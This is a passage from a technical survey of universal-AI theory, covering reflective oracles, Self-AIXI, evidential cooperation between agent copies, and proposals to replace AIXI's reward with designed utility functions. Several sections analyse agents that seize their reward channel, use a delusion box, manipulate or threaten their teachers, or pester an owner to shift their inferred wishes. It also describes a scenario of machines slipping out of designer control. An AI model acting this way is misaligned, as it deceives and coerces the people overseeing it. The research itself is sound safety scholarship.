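Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof doesn't provide a way to compute one. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed in 2016 that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem for the class of all policies that a program with access to the oracle can follow. This very large class contains all computable policies and the best policies of agents that spread their beliefs over the class.

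A program with the oracle can estimate the probability that another program produces a given output by repeatedly halving an interval. It queries the oracle on whether the probability exceeds one half, then on whether it exceeds one quarter or three quarters, depending on the first answer. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. The program can never establish that the probability is exactly one half, so it cannot construct the contradiction that would make the system inconsistent.

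Wyeth and colleagues prove two main results about play. One is that in a repeated game where the players know the payoffs and see each other's moves, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs eventually play almost as if they were in an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is a little surprising for Matching Pennies, where equilibrium requires random play, because a Bayesian agent never expects to gain by randomizing. The oracle supplies the randomness when two actions have exactly equal value.

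When the players do not know the game, Bayesian planning is not enough, because a player may believe that exploring is too dangerous, as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and acts for a time as if it were true. They prove that some limit-computable policies of this kind become approximate best responses to each other in any computable game, with a probability that tends to 1.

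Limit computability is much weaker than it may sound. A program could print better and better approximations to one of these policies forever, but no one would ever know whether the action it currently recommends is the right one. Wyeth and colleagues also acknowledge that equilibrium arises naturally here only to the extent that it is natural to give all the players the same oracle.

### Self-AIXI

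The agents so far predict each other, and each simply computes its own next action. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent that also predicts itself. Self-AIXI has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates by watching its own actions. It then chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

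where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the total discounted reward it expects if, after history $h$, it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum in every future cycle. Self-AIXI's has one maximum, in the present cycle, and relies on self-prediction for the rest.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.4 now, or wait and then choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. Ignoring the discount for one step of delay, AIXI values waiting at 1, because its formula assumes that it will make the best choice later. Self-AIXI values waiting at the probability it assigns to choosing the reward of 1. It waits if this probability is 0.9, but if it is 0.3, it takes the 0.4 and never sees what it would have chosen after waiting. It may still come to assign a higher probability to the better choice, because it has maximised in other situations and $\zeta$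 can learn that pattern.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges in expectation to AIXI's under two conditions. First, Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the policies in $\zeta$. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, and they leave the choice of a suitable class to later work. Second, Self-AIXI's self-predictions must not be much worse off its usual path than on it. This is measured by the gap between the best achievable value and the value the agent predicts for itself. The expected gap after whichever action makes it largest must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected gap on the agent's own path, where $1+\alpha$ is less than 1 divided by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, this allows an excess of less than about 11 per cent.

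Catt and colleagues conjecture that the second condition holds except in exotic cases. But Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the very case that would make the agent universal. The grain-of-truth condition has fared better: both they and Wyeth and colleagues have since shown how reflective oracles can satisfy it for Self-AIXI. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others. These results support self-prediction as a method of saving computation, though they do not bear on the idealised theorem. (Some researchers also read Self-AIXI as an agent that seeks empowerment, roughly influence over its own future percepts, but its definition mentions only reward.)

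### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI learns about its environment only from percepts and about its policy only from its actions. The two sets of beliefs never touch, so the agent has a self-model but does not treat itself as part of the world. Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, merges them. A hypothesis in this framework is a universe $\lambda$, which gives a probability to every history of actions and percepts together, and the agent's beliefs are a mixture

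$$\rho(h)=\sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\,\lambda(h).$$

The agent updates the weights $w(\lambda)$ on its own actions as well as its percepts. It evaluates an action by predicting what will happen given that it takes that action. Its choice therefore counts as evidence about which universe it lives in, and so about what other agents there will do. This is evidential decision theory, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the action causes.

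Expectations of this kind are defined only if every action has a positive probability, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. Without it, the agent would be in the same position as Emmy, who was certain that she would take the five dollars, so the value of taking the ten was undefined. A wide class of universes easily meets the condition, because it only has to include one universe in which everything is random.

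If $\rho$ also contains a grain of truth, its predictions of both percepts and the agent's own actions converge to the true probabilities. The proof is the classical one for Bayesian mixtures, but the grain-of-truth assumption is more demanding than before. The true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the agent's prior, so changing the prior also changes what the prior must contain. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the assumption in two ways. One uses reflective oracles. The other uses a new predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, whose hypothesis class includes programs that use the predictor itself. They prove that this predictor exists.

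Beliefs about self and world are coupled when the weight of a universe differs from the product of the weights of its two parts, the policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling with a logarithm, which they call the degree of functional similarity:

$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

Suppose an agent thinks that it follows one of two policies, with probability one half each, and thinks the same about an opponent. If the beliefs are independent, each of the four combinations has a weight of 1/4. If the agent is sure that both follow the same policy, each matching combination has a weight of 1/2, and $S$ is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. The upper limit on its total log loss in a matching universe falls from 2 bits to 1, because the agent also learns about its opponent when it learns about itself.

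Such similarities can arise because two agents have a common origin, like copies of one AI system or animals that share genes, or because they found the same solution to the same problem. A universal prior automatically favours them, because a program for a universe with two copies of an agent describes the agent only once and is therefore shorter than a program with two unrelated agents of similar complexity. Meulemans and colleagues prove that on average the coupled mixture predicts at least as well as the decoupled one. But the average uses the agent's own coupled prior, so the result assumes that worlds with similar agents are as common as the agent believes.

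### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

Coupled beliefs can change what an agent does. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, with these rewards for the agent:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so a causal reasoner defects, and two copies of it playing each other get 1 each. An evidential reasoner that knows it is playing a copy of itself expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

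The agent can cooperate without being certain that its opponent is a copy. Let $s$ be the probability that the opponent is a copy, and $c$ the probability that an unrelated opponent would cooperate. Cooperating has an expected reward of $2s+(1-s)2c$, and defecting has $s+(1-s)(1+2c)$. The difference is $2s-1$, so with these rewards the agent cooperates whenever $s$ is above one half, whatever the value of $c$.

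Meulemans and colleagues extend this to repeated play between two agents that are in fact identical but do not know it. Each cares only about the present round and begins with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is a copy. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from the prior defects for the first $k$ rounds when its opponent does too. If the agents are copies, a run of $k$ mutual defections needs one such policy and has probability $m_k$. If they are unrelated, it needs two and has probability $m_k^2$. After the run, Bayes' rule gives

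$$s=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}.$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that $m_k=0.05+0.95\times2^{-k}$, so 5 per cent of the prior weight is on policies that defect for ever. Then $s$ rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and, after four mutual defections, 0.504. The agents cooperate from the fifth round on. Mutual defection leads them to cooperate because it is the kind of coincidence that copies would produce. If $\alpha$ were below 1/21, or about 0.048, they would defect for ever.

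A causal decision theorist can accept the arithmetic for $s$ and reject the conclusion, because nothing the agent does now can affect the opponent's move. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible and partly because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. These are reasons to study such agents, but they do not establish which rule is rational.

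### Embedded equilibria

Mutual cooperation here is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent would gain by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium. It requires that each agent's policy be best according to its own beliefs about the universe, and that those beliefs assign the right probabilities to what actually happens, though they may be wrong about actions nobody takes. Copies satisfy both conditions if they cooperate because each believes the other will match its choice.

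Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents in repeated games converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if they see each other's moves, know their own reward functions, and have beliefs that contain grains of truth and uncertainty. If all the agents also share the same mixture, their play comes close to an embedded equilibrium, a stricter notion in which everyone agrees on what would follow if an agent deviated. This agreement depends on a probability distribution over possible universes that nature or a designer has to provide.

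The result is much weaker when agents do not know how rewards depend on actions. They still converge to a version of the equilibrium that allows for private information. But for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, each agent may expect disaster if it departs from its policy. The equilibrium condition alone therefore rules out almost no behavior, and what the agents do depends on their priors. In this setting, an agent without coupled beliefs can also come to cooperate, because it falsely believes that its move causes the opponent's.

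### What self-prediction leaves open

Consistent self-prediction ends the self-model regress through circularity. The fixed-point theorems show that a consistent state exists, but they do not select one. With a different reflective oracle, the drivers would have chosen the other side of the road, and with an $\alpha$ of 0.04 instead of 0.1, the twins would have kept defecting. The consistent state has to be selected by the prior or a shared oracle, so ending the regress this way makes more depend on the prior.

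The utility is still an input in all of these papers. Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent a lookup table that assigns a number to each outcome. Catt and colleagues include the reward in the percept, as Hutter did. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' convergence theorems either receive the reward in the same way or know their reward function from the start. The grain-of-truth and grain-of-uncertainty conditions restrict an agent's probabilities but not its utility function.

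The twins example shows how much this leaves undecided. If we replace every reward $r$ in the table by $3-r$, mutual defection is worth 2 to each agent, mutual cooperation is worth 1, and an agent that cooperates against a defector gets 3. The two moves have exchanged roles, so the same evidential reasoning now leads the copies to defect together, even though they predict themselves and each other as accurately as before.

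A better argument for linking self-prediction to utility is that agents with different utilities predict different actions for themselves. In Solomonoff's theory, an agent that values $r$ and one that values $1-r$ can make identical predictions until they also predict their own actions. Anyone who could inspect an accurate self-model would therefore learn a good deal about what the agent wants. But the self-model is learned from actions the agent has already chosen using its utility function. Suppose we remove the reward and let an agent do whatever it predicts it will do. If it is certain that it will always turn left, it turns left and its prediction comes true, and the same holds for any other policy. Even an agent that had solved the anvil problem, and so could foresee that a falling anvil would destroy its hardware, would have no reason to step aside if it had predicted standing still.

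## AIXI's reward signal and the utility functions proposed to replace it

An agent that predicts itself correctly still needs something that makes one future better for it than another, and in AIXI this is the reward. If a teacher supplies the reward, the teacher's own wants have to be explained in turn. If a device supplies it, the agent can get more reward by taking over the device. Since 2011, several researchers have proposed replacing the reward with a utility function, but in each proposal a designer still has to supply the function or the rule for finding it.

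### Hutter on where rewards come from

Hutter argues in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that most known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some reward or utility, so a theory of goal-driven agents is enough. AIXI uses a prior to handle uncertainty about its environment, but it has no such prior over which utility function to maximise.

Hutter writes that the theory solves all conceptual problems and that "only" computational ones remain, but his article lists nearly thirty open problems, ranked by importance. The grain-of-truth problem comes first and the search for natural Turing machines second. None of the problems concerns the source of rewards. In the one about several interacting agents, he takes the rewards from the rules of a game. This works for chess because the rules determine who has won, but a player's reason for wanting to win has to come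 from somewhere else.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asks directly, "But who provides the rewards, and how?" He suggests that pleasure and pain might serve as rewards for animals, and they do explain a lot of behaviour. This account fits humans less well. They choose their goals very flexibly, especially in childhood, and often pursue them at the expense of long-term pleasure, though they seldom disown the evolved desires to survive, procreate and dominate.

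Hutter expects that designers of superintelligent machines could try out many goals at first but would lose control once machines built further machines. Competition for computing resources would then favour machines that aim to acquire resources, until these machines made up most of the population. This account explains what causes later goals without requiring a teacher, but it starts with agents that already have goals. Hutter also says he has not considered whether such futures are desirable.

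### Teachers and devices

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate the teacher from the device in their notation. A principal, the person whose wishes the agent should serve, looks at the state $s$ of the world and issues an inner reward $\check r=u(s)$. The agent sees only

$$r=d_s(\check r),$$

where the "self-delusion function" $d_s$ describes what happens to the number on its way to the agent. In an honest state, $d_s$ leaves the number unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensor so that it always reports 1, then $d_s(\check r)=1$ whatever the principal thinks.

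The utility $u$ in this formula belongs to the principal. A reward-maximising agent serves $u$ only as long as $r$ and $\check r$ agree, and the formula does not explain why the principal has this $u$.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) considers agents whose reward comes from an implemented reward function, a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent that maximises this number may have an incentive to change the program or its output. If the designers train the program on human feedback, the agent may also have an incentive to influence the feedback. Researchers often call such behaviour wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire.

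Hutter thinks that AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He also thinks it would probably not "take drugs", meaning hack its own reward system, because an early death would make its total reward small. Whether he is right about the drugs depends on how long the agent would survive after the hack. Suppose an agent has 100 cycles left and would receive 0.6 reward per cycle from honest work, or 60 in total. If a hacked signal gives 1 per cycle, hacking is better whenever the agent would survive for more than 60 cycles afterwards, so the risk of death deters it only from more dangerous hacks.

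Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument more general in 2011 with the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it sees them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out their reasoning for reward-maximisers. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and $r$ the average reward it can earn without using the box, on a scale where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $rP+(1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box once

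$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r=0.8$, this happens when $P$ passes 0.83, and exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as the agent likes. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, but they apply to any prior. Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion about agents that seek correct predictions, though not about agents that seek knowledge. A better predictor would not be safer, because it would just find the box sooner.

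### Utilities over histories

Daniel Dewey's response in 2011 was to remove the reward from the percept and give the agent a utility function on histories. His observation-utility agent chooses

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}u(h)\,\xi(h),$$

where $h$ is the whole history $a_1o_1\dots a_mo_m$ and $\xi(h)$ is its weight under the universal prior. Anja Heinisch proposed the same change to AIXI in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012). The agent now computes the number itself, with a function that it has from the start, so there is no reward channel to seize.

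A designer must still give a value to every possible history. With ten actions and ten percepts there are $10^{20}$ histories of ten cycles, so in practice the designer has to write a rule. If the rule gives a high value to histories in which the camera shows a clean room, the agent can hang a photograph of one in front of the camera. Since $u$ also depends on the agent's actions, the designer could penalise hanging photographs. But Alex Mennen objects in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) that the agent would exploit any flaw in such a penalty, so the designer would have to foresee every trick.

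Dewey's second proposal spares the designer from writing down one correct utility function. A value learner has a pool of candidates $u_1,u_2,\dots$ and a rule for judging from its history which of them is right. In the formula above, it replaces $u(h)$ by

$$\bar u(h)=\sum_i P(u_i\mid h)\,u_i(h).$$

Dewey concluded that value learners are in some ways easier to design. However, a careless choice of $P(u_i\mid h)$ brings back the delusion box problem. A commenter on Heinisch's post warns that an agent that can influence its later utility functions will steer towards ones that are easy to satisfy.

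Suppose an agent does not know whether its owner wants an essay or a doodle, and has time for only one. The best essay it can write is worth 0.4 to an owner who wants an essay, and a doodle is worth 1 to an owner who wants a doodle. Anything else is worth 0. If the agent leaves the owner alone, it assigns probability 0.8 to his wanting an essay, so its best option is to write one, with expected utility $0.8\times0.4=0.32$. If it pesters him until he asks for a doodle, and its rule for inferring what he wants treats requests as accurate, the probability that he wants a doodle rises to 0.9. Drawing one then has expected utility 0.9, so the agent will pester him.

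A better rule would use a prior over what owners want and a model of how each kind of owner behaves when pestered. If owners who want essays also give in, the request is not evidence of what the owner wants, so the probability stays at 0.8 and the agent gains nothing by pestering. But the designer then needs a theory of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. A man who lights a cigarette a week after resolving to quit may be acting on his values or failing to, and a longer record of his smoking wouldn't show which.

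The sum $\bar u(h)$ is itself a function of the history, so every value learner acts like some observation-utility agent. The designer now has to choose $P(u_i\mid h)$ instead of $u$. This may well be easier, because people can point to evidence of what they want more readily than they can describe it completely, but someone still has to decide what counts as evidence.

### Utilities over programs

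Mennen objects to any utility that depends only on what the agent does and sees. In his version the utility depends on the program that runs the world:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1..o_m}u(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Apart from the missing rewards, the formula differs from AIXI's only in that Mennen moves the utility inside the sum over programs, where it can refer to each program $q$ separately. Since $q$ and the actions together determine everything that happens, $u$ can take account of events that the agent never observes. In a program where the room is still dirty behind the photograph, $u$ can give the dirty room a low value. Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading.

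The conclusion depends on a utility function that can identify the room in any program. Some programs might represent the room as particles, others might represent it as fields, and others might compute the camera image by a shortcut that includes no room. AIXI's prior is universal because it includes all of these programs, so the utility function for Mennen's agent must work for all of them.

A further objection is that evidence favours hypotheses that predict percepts well, whether or not they get utility right. Suppose two programs produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, but differ in what happens to a stranger the agent will never meet. Pressing a button cures the stranger in the first program (utility 1) and makes the stranger ill in the second (utility −1). If the programs are 1,000 and 1,003 bits long, their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, and no percept can change that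 ratio. Pressing the button then has an expected utility of $\tfrac89-\tfrac19$, or about 0.78. On a reference machine that reverses the two lengths, it is about −0.78.

Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not help here, because it concerns percepts, about which the two programs agree. The choice between these reference machines makes no difference to a predictor, but it permanently determines whether Mennen's agent cures or sickens the stranger. The problem may be worse if the true world is not among the programs, for instance because it contains something as hard to compute as AIXI. The programs with the most weight would then be approximations that predict percepts well, but their hidden parts need not resemble those of the world.

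Heinisch later pointed out that any behaviour produced by utilities over programs can also be produced by utilities over histories. One can assign each history the weighted average of $u(q,a_1..a_m)$ over the programs consistent with it. An agent that maximises this average makes the same choices as Mennen's. The advantage of Mennen's formula is therefore that it makes the utility function easier to describe. A designer can state what matters in the world, and the prior determines which histories are evidence of it.

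### Utilities over a learned model

Hibbard draws a more modest solution from introspection. When he can't see or hear his dogs, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges from his mental model of them that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs, he has a motive to avoid delusions that would make the model inaccurate.

His agent works in two steps. After history $h$, it finds the single most probable model of its environment,

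$$\lambda(h):=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$ and $P(h\mid q)$ the probability that $q$ produces the observations in $h$. Call the winner $q_0$. The agent then averages over the sequences $z$ of hidden states that the model might have gone through:

$$u(h):=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

The designer does not have to know the model beforehand, but must give specifications that the agent can match to structures in it. To pick out a particular person, the designer might give a name and address, a physical description and photographs. Hibbard distinguishes three cases. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, the utility can refer to it directly. If the designer knows something about it, as with the physical world, specifications may work. A designer who knows nothing about it cannot define a model-based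 utility.

Hibbard therefore gives up universality to specify what the agent values. This seems sensible for a machine that will only operate on Earth, but it makes the utility function depend on the designer's knowledge as well as the designer's wishes. Hibbard acknowledges that if the specifications match nothing in the learned model, the agent fails or keeps searching. They might also match the wrong thing, such as a mannequin. And because the agent evaluates histories using only its most probable model, it can ignore a serious possibility. If it gives probability 0.55 to a model with a clean room and 0.45 to one with a photograph of a clean room, it values the history as if the room were certainly clean.

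The agent also needs a reason to learn before it has a useful model. Hibbard gives it a separate training utility until some step $M$, then switches to the model-based utility, perhaps mixed with the training utility if learning should continue. The designer supplies both functions and chooses $M$. Hibbard also proves, under some usual assumptions, that an agent given the chance to modify its own utility function will not do so. The agent judges any change by its current utility function, so it will keep that function even if it is a bad one.

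### Agents that their environment computes

In all these formulas the agent's own computation remains outside the world. Orseau and Ring removed this boundary in 2012 with what they called space-time embedded intelligence. Their environment runs the agent, which at any moment is a string of bits in the environment's memory. The environment can slow these bits down, change them or erase them, as a falling anvil might. In a simplified notation, the best agent is

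$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\,:\,\ell(\pi)\le l}\;\mathbb E_\rho\Big[\sum_t\gamma_t\,u(h_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's initial program, of at most $l$ bits, and $h_t$ is the world's history up to time $t$. The distribution $\rho$ represents the designers' beliefs about the world, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount that gives less weight to later times.

The designers carry out this maximisation before they switch the agent on, and $u$ is their utility. The program they select, $\pi^*$, need not contain $u$ or calculate expected values. If the designers want a warm house and have little memory to spare, $\pi^*$ could be a thermostat. A program that would take over its sensors and neglect the house scores badly under $u$, so the designers would reject it if they foresaw what it would do.

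This proposal treats embodiment more realistically than the others, and it also shows most clearly where the utility comes from. The agent's apparent goals come from its designers, who already have goals. One could explain the designers' goals by treating the designers as products of some earlier optimisation, but the formula would then need another $u$ for whoever carried that out. The formula applies to natural selection only if selection has a utility function, or if something else can take the place of $u$.

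### Utilities that have no best policy

All these agents average utility over possible worlds, but for some utility functions that average is undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that if the utility function is unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc calls the assumptions behind the proof plausible, except for "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption".

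The average utility over hypotheses can fail to exist. Suppose that hypothesis $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and that the utility is $2^n$ if it is true. Each hypothesis then contributes $2^{-n}\times2^n=1$, and the sum grows without limit. If the signs of the utilities alternate, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 without settling. Universal priors produce more extreme cases, because a short program can describe an enormous number. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight, but the largest number that a program of $n$ bits can print grows faster than any computable function of $n$. If utility can grow as fast as these numbers, longer hypotheses contribute ever larger terms.

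AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and its lifetime is finite, and Mennen assumes a bounded utility function. Neither solution works for an agent that values each additional happy life or each additional descendant equally, without limit.

An agent may have no best policy even if its utility function is bounded. In Mennen's example, the agent can output $a$ or $b$ at each step. If it outputs $b$ for the first time at step $n$, its utility is $1-1/n$, and if it never does, its utility is 0. Waiting one more step before outputting $b$ always gives a higher utility, so an agent that always takes the action that leaves a higher utility possible outputs $a$ forever and gets 0. Wyeth and Hutter give almost the same example. Mennen suggests that such an agent could choose a tiny $\varepsilon$ at the start and commit to a policy whose utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the limit.

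Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition excludes these cases. For any infinite history $\omega$, the best and worst utilities among all continuations of its first $n$ steps must both approach $u(\omega)$ as $n$ grows. In the example, the history in which the agent outputs $a$ forever has utility 0, but after any number of steps it can still switch to a continuation with utility close to 1, so $u$ is not continuous. When the sets of actions and percepts are finite, continuity also implies that the utility is bounded, which rules out de Blanc's problem.

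The condition excludes some aims that people might have. For example, let $u$ be 1 if a family line never dies out and 0 if it does. However long the line has lasted, it may still end, so the worst continuation of a surviving history always has utility 0 and never approaches 1. A discounted sum over the generations in which the line survives would satisfy the condition, but it is a different aim, and someone would have to choose the discount.

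### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Programs that stop producing percepts leave some of the prior's probability missing. Wyeth and Hutter measure the loss at a history $x$ as

$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_a\nu(xa),$$

where $a$ runs over the symbols that could come next. One of their examples is a hypothesis about a binary sequence that gives probability 1/4 to an initial 0 and 1/4 to an initial 1, and after that behaves like a fair coin. It loses half of its probability before the first symbol and none later. AIXI's reward formula never had to deal with this loss explicitly, because it counts only the rewards that arrive. A utility function on whole histories must deal with it, since a hypothesis that stops early never supplies a whole history.

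One reading treats the loss as the probability that the sequence ends, which for an agent would mean death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences fits this reading. It gives each finite sequence $x$ probability $L_\nu(x)$ of being the whole sequence. The designer then assigns utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones, and the agent maximises expected utility in the usual way.

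The other reading treats the loss as ignorance. A program that stops has failed to predict, which is no evidence that the world will stop. The hypothesis then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, each of which distributes the missing probability over the possible continuations in its own way. Such a set is called a credal set and belongs to the theory of imprecise probability, which lets a person decline to give exact odds. To make choices, the agent also needs a rule for using the set. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility in the set:

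$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p}\int u\,dp,$$

where $p$ ranges over the distributions in the set. An agent that maximises this quantity prepares for the worst continuation.

An example with two hypotheses shows how much the reading matters. An agent can open a door or stay where it is, and staying has utility 0.7 under both hypotheses. H1, with probability 0.7, predicts that opening the door leads to a history of utility 0.9. H2, with probability 0.3, predicts nothing after the door opens. Histories that continue beyond that point can have any utility from 0 to 1, and the designer has assigned a utility of 0.4 to a history that ends there.

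| Treatment of H2's missing prediction | Calculation for opening | Opening | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ignorance, worst continuation | 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Ignorance, H2 left out after opening | 1 × 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The agent opens the door if it interprets the loss as death and stays if it prepares for the worst. The last row follows a proposal by Solomonoff to drop any hypothesis that has stopped predicting and rescale the rest. Under the death interpretation, the decision also depends on the value of dying. The agent opens the door only if a history that ends there is worth more than about 0.23, and data about doors could not provide that figure.

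For ordinary AIXI, the death reading and the pessimistic reading of ignorance give the same values. When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation brings no further reward, just as death does. The readings differ when the lowest reward is not 0. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time it is taken, the interaction ends before the reward arrives with probability one half. Rewards at step $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$. Under the death reading, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the safe action is better. The pessimistic reading assigns the missing probability to the worst possible rewards, which in this environment are 1 forever. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the risky action is better.

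Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already shown, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that losing probability is equivalent, for a value-maximiser, to entering a death state with a reward of 0 for ever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore try to avoid death if its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seek it if they lie between −1 and 0. For example, if ten cycles remain and life brings a reward of 0.6 in each, living is worth 6 and death 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −4 but leaves death at 0, so the agent now seeks death. The subtraction would be harmless if every history had the same length. Under the pessimistic reading, by contrast, the shifted agent would treat the missing probability as a loss of 10 and avoid it.

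The choice of reading also affects computability. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function and the hypothesis from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. Under the death reading, approximating the value from below can fail, for instance when rewards are negative. The gain is modest, because it does not make the best action computable.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability represents the agent's death. They acknowledge that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability. Neither the death reading nor the ignorance reading seems adequate for an embodied agent. A falling anvil can end the agent's percepts, but a program can also stop for unrelated reasons. The agent needs hypotheses that distinguish these cases, and it needs to assign a value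 to histories that continue without it.

### Choosing the utility separately

Wyeth and Hutter want a version of AIXI that lets a user insert a utility function as a module. Wyeth has said elsewhere that choosing a function that matches human values is roughly equivalent to the whole problem of making an AI system pursue what people want. He thinks AIXI "modularizes" that problem rather than solving it, so researchers can study learning and planning without first settling the goal.

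This seems a fair description of what the theory achieves for continuous utilities over histories, but the separation is less complete for utilities over worlds. In the example of the stranger, changing the reference machine reverses what the agent does even though the utility function stays the same, and no observation can correct this. A designer who wanted the stranger cured would have to choose the prior with that in mind.

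## Prediction, knowledge and survival as built-in goals

A designer can also choose a utility function that doesn't refer to anything specific in the world. An agent might aim to predict its percepts, to learn as much as it can, or to keep running. In each case it can calculate its own score, because the score depends only on its percepts, probabilities and code. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent of this kind as halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, and as completely autonomous because it needs no teacher.

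### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau introduced the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which compares four universal agents. Along with each action, the agent sends the box a program, which the box runs on the next observation before the agent sees it.

The four agents plan in the same way and differ only in their utilities and in how they weigh the future.

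| Agent | Utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations satisfy a goal, at most once | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each percept it predicts correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior weight of the environments that still fit the history, at a set time ahead | Not consistently |

As before, the reward-seeker sets its reward to the maximum once it is confident enough that the box exists. The goal-seeker needs less confidence because its utility halves with every cycle of delay. Suppose three particular observations would satisfy its goal and getting them without the box takes ten actions. If $P$ is the probability that the box exists, using it is worth at least $P\times2^{-3}$, while getting the observations without it is worth $2^{-10}$. The agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$,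 or 1/128.

For the prediction-seeker, the argument depends on how fast a universal predictor learns. With binary percepts and deterministic environments, each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes about $\log_2(1/w)$ errors in learning an environment with prior weight $w$. The environments that contain a box have more combined weight than the true environment. If these weights were $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-1000}$, the agent would need about 20 errors to learn that it has a box and about 1,000 to learn how its world works. After the first 20, it can program the box to show a constant sequence and avoid the remaining errors.

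The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out environments. A constant picture from the box fits every environment that contains a box, so the weight of the remaining environments cannot fall below $2^{-20}$. Observing the world can reduce this weight towards $2^{-1000}$, so the agent does not use the box most of the time.

Ring and Orseau deliberately present these claims as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs. The thresholds for the reward-seeker and the goal-seeker follow from simple inequalities, but they matter only if $P$ gets high enough. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for this to happen. An agent with a dogmatic prior might expect such a bad result from the box that it never tries it. The claim about the knowledge-seeker is weaker because it concerns a version of the agent that already knows the true environment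 when it plans. Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to end up behaving the same way.

### An agent whose goal is to survive

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. In every cycle, the agent proposes its next program, the environment decides which program it gets, and an infinitely fast outside computer runs that program. The agent can now die, in the sense that something else can replace it.

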